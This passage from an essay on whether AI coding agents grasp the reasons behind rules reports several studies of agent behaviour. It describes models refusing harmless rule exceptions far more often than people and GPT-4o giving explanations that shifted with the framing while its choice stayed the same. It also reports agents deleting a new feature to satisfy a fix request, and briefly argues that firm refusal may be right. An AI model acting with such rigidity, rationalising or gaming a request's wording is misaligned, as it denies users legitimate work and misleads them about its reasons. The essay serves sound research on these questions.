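These results are hard to explain if models learn only the usual wording of rules and verdicts. The models in the first study answered with just a number, so their judgement could depend on a rule's purpose even when they wrote no reasoning. But the stories stated the purpose, whereas a coding agent may have to find it among hundreds of files. Judging whether somebody broke a rule is also different from deciding whether to make an exception.

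Models seem to be much stricter than people about rules when they have to decide. In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025) gave 303 people and 13 models, including o1 and Claude Opus 4, six situations in which sticking to a rule might be pointless. In one, a friend wants flour for a birthday cake and asks you not to spend more than $10, but the flour costs $10.01. In that case, 92.3% of the people bought the flour, while the models usually refused. The researchers varied the size of each exception in ten steps, which gave 60 cases. In all 60, people were significantly more willing to make an exception than OpenAI's models were, and in 48 they were significantly more willing than Google's models.

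GPT-4o's explanations changed to suit the request. When the researchers asked it to judge by consequences, its explanation was that spending the extra cent might upset the friend. When they asked it to consider virtues, its explanation was that the purchase could be a minor breach of integrity. It refused both times, so the explanations probably didn't determine its choice.

Fine-tuning OpenAI's models on only 50 examples of human decisions and explanations made their choices much more like people's, even in situations unrelated to the examples. Explanations worked better than yes-or-no answers alone. This suggests that written reasons can teach a model something about choices, and it is better evidence for that than the experiments on pull requests. The result may not carry over to code, where the reason for a rule is often harder to see than in everyday cases such as buying flour.

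The models in this study date from 2024 and 2025. An agent that spends other people's money or edits their code may be right to treat a limit as firm and refuse when it can't tell how much the limit matters.

In a newer example, coding agents sometimes followed the letter of a request but defeated its purpose. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), researchers planted faults in pull requests and told agents to fix any problems the pull requests introduced. An agent can remove those problems by deleting the new feature, but the pull request exists to add that feature. Working alone, Anthropic's Fable model deleted the feature in 44 of 125 runs, Sonnet in 31 and Haiku in 13. With a tool that reported removed features, the numbers fell to 0, 2 and 7. The agents could therefore usually keep the feature when the tool drew their attention to it, and Fable's greater ability had not stopped it from deleting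 the feature when it worked alone.

### When the agent should ask

Sometimes a project's files don't show which reason applies. A third copy of the clinic's project, for example, could leave out both the explanation of the rule and any sign of whether the database keeps its own log. The request and the code would be the same as before, and the tests would accept either way of importing the appointments. A good agent would ask before choosing, but an evaluation that recorded only whether the agent used the module wouldn't show whether it had asked.

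Asking also takes someone's time and may delay the work. If nobody is available, the agent can compare the harm from the two possible mistakes. Using the module unnecessarily wastes one night. If a gap in the audit log would do as much harm as 100 wasted nights, the bulk import is the better choice only when the probability that it would leave a gap is below 1%. So an agent that used the module in the third copy might be attending closely to the possible reasons for the rule. An agent that guessed would be taking a poor risk, even if the database turned out to have its own log.

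*AM-Bench* (2026) makes this kind of comparison by pairing complete and incomplete versions of the same tasks and recording when agents ask for clarification. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports 100 runs each for three older models on incomplete office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through its work and Claude Sonnet 4.5 halfway through, which in the clinic example could be after the import had begun.

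Asking often isn't enough to show good judgement, because an agent could ask every time. Such an agent would also ask in the other copies of the clinic's project, even though their documents already contain the answer.

### What a convincing experiment would need

To test whether coding agents follow the reasons for a project's rules, researchers would need to write new projects, because a model may remember how developers changed a well-known one. Nunes and colleagues solved the same problem by writing new stories. Researchers would also need many projects. Zhu and colleagues repeated each condition 15 times, but mostly in a single program, and an agent that handled the clinic's import correctly 15 times would still have handled only one rule. Forty projects with four versions each and five attempts per version would take 800 runs, far fewer than Zhu and colleagues carried out.

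Each rule should have at least two plausible reasons that call for different code in some situation, like the audit and the replaceable database. Some projects should include the reason in writing, while others should contain only traces of it, such as a staff number that every function requires. The reason and the fact that undermines it should be in different files, so that the agent has to connect them. The request shouldn't include an instruction to follow existing conventions, because using the module might then be right in every version.

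The researchers would also have to check that the agent can write both kinds of import when told which to use. In SWE-Shield, agents often broke constraints even after receiving them, so a wrong choice may reflect poor execution. An agent that avoided the bulk import because it couldn't write one that worked would appear to be following the rule.

Finally, developers who are new to the projects should do the same tasks with the same files, since they will miss some reasons too. If the relevant fact changed their choices by 40 percentage points and the agents' by 35, we would have little basis for saying that the agents lacked an understanding that ordinary developers have. The people who wrote the projects could also do the tasks, to show how much it helps to know the reasons already. Some developers and agents should explain their choice before they write any code and others only afterwards,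 because having to give a reason may change what they do.
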